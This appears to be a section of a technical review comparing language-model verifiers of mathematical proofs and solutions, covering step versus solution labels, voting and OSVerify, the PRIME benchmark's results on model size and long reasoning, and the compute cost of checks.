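### Labels for steps and labels for solutions

The kind of label also affects how much repeated checking seems to help. Huang and colleagues score one verdict per proof, so a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it objects to the wrong step. *Hard2Verify* instead required the vote to be right about each step.

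The same verifier scores much higher on rejecting flawed solutions than on catching individual wrong steps, because detecting one wrong step is enough to reject a solution. At high effort, the smaller GPT-OSS model caught 57.3% of wrong steps but rejected 77.2% of flawed solutions. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters caught 37.6% and rejected 57.6%. The published rates imply 158 flawed solutions containing 780 wrong steps, or about five each.

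The choice of label explains why voting can both fail and succeed on the same benchmark. Nie and colleagues found that 16-call votes did help on these problems, where only the verdict on the whole solution had to be right. They also chose how many objections would reject a solution instead of requiring a majority.

### Checking the objections

When a verifier raises false alarms, rejecting a solution at the first objection discards too many sound ones. OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids many of these wrong rejections by checking each objection. It looks for errors in the whole solution, its halves and its quarters, then makes 16 calls per proposed error to judge whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error receives, and OSVerify rejects the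 solution if this score exceeds a threshold.

The table shows the share of flawed solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. The simpler method takes a vote over 16 checks of the whole solution.

| Problems | GPT-OSS-120B, voting | GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify | GPT-5-mini, voting | GPT-5-mini, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
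| *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Research-level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

On all three sets, the weaker model with OSVerify beats the stronger one with voting. The gap between the models is 19.7, 13.7 and 6.7 points with voting, but 12.5, 1.0 and 2.0 with OSVerify, so the measured benefit of a stronger verifier depends heavily on the method.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. Voting stopped improving as the number of votes grew, and on the research-level problems, OSVerify with GPT-OSS-120B rejected more flawed solutions than voting did at every token budget Nie and colleagues tested. But they chose the thresholds on the test solutions, which makes both methods look better than they would on new solutions. Some results also varied a lot when they resampled the checks, with a standard deviation of 14 points for GPT-OSS-120B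 on the Putnam problems.

Checks can also come from different models. Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) combines many weak verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It bases these estimates largely on how the verifiers' verdicts agree. If verifiers err independently, the ideal weight for one with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a verifier that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time. The more accurate verifier would outweigh five of the weaker ones that disagreed with it, but would lose to them in a simple majority vote. Weaver uses the combined score to select a final answer, so its success doesn't show that the verifiers can find wrong steps.

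### Size and reasoning on one test

*PRIME* (February 2026) tests verifiers on the same 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics and science, so the effects of size and reasoning can be compared. The verifier sees the correct final answer and must judge whether the solution's answer and reasoning are both right. Average accuracy rises from 75.2% for Qwen3-4B to 81.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and 88.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

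Reasoning at length has an effect of similar size. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems for models that come in versions with and without long reasoning.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 versions | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 86.7% |
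| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 86.0% |

With long reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B beats four of the five much larger or commercial models that don't use it. It also comes within about two points of GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 78.3% on these problems. The versions with and without long reasoning may differ in other ways, especially for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, whose two versions are separately trained models.

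Larger models had a clearer advantage on solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Qwen3-4B caught 22.1% of these, Qwen3-8B 29.4%, GPT-OSS-20B 36.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 45.9%. The comparison may understate the largest model's lead, because *PRIME* includes only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had given inconsistent verdicts in eight trials. What a verifier has learned to check can matter more than its size. CompassVerifier, which has 32 billion parameters but was built mainly to compare final answers, caught 4.7%.

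The same pattern appears when verifiers are used to train a solver. An 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 34.2% on seven benchmarks when trained on rewards from CompassVerifier, and 34.4% with the far smaller Qwen3-4B. It scored much higher with GPT-OSS-20B, at 41.3%, but only slightly higher again with GPT-OSS-120B, at 41.7%.

### What a check costs

Training a solver can take millions of checks, so *PRIME* also compares verifiers by compute, measured as the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the verifier writes. To illustrate with invented token counts, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that writes 6,000 tokens uses 24,000 units (billions of parameters times tokens), 50% more than the 16,000 used by a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes 500 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, so it would use 30,000 units to write 6,000 tokens,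 only 25% more than the 4-billion-parameter model. Among the verifiers *PRIME* compared, accuracy generally rose with compute.

Step scorers write no tokens, so to include them the measure must also count the tokens a verifier reads. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens. The 72-billion-parameter step scorer then uses 72 × 500 = 36,000 units of compute. GenPRM writes an average of 2,771 tokens per MATH solution, so one check by its 7-billion-parameter version uses 7 × (500 + 2,771), or about 23,000 units, but scores lower than the step scorer on ProcessBench. With eight checks it scores higher, but uses about 183,000 units, five times as much as the step scorer. The small verifier may still be the practical choice for a developer whose hardware can't hold the larger model.

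Whether to spend a fixed budget on size or on longer reasoning depends on how quickly errors fall with each. As an illustration, suppose the error rate is

F = k / (N^a × T^b)

where N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens per check and k a constant. If the budget C = N × T is fixed, this becomes F = kN^(b − a) / C^b. A larger verifier is then the better purchase only if a is greater than b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, doubling the size and halving the reasoning would raise the error rate by about 7%. None of these experiments estimates both exponents, and the gains from voting show that a complete formula would also need the number of checks and the rule for combining them.

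Checking effort can determine which of the two GPT-OSS models verifies more accurately. On *Hard2Verify*, the larger model leads by 1.8 points when both use low effort and by 3.7 when both use high effort. It leads by 15 points when only it uses high effort and trails by 9.5 when only the smaller model does. A curve of verification accuracy against parameter count can therefore rise steeply, stay nearly flat or fall, depending on the effort each model uses. The experimenter has to fix that effort before the curve is well defined.
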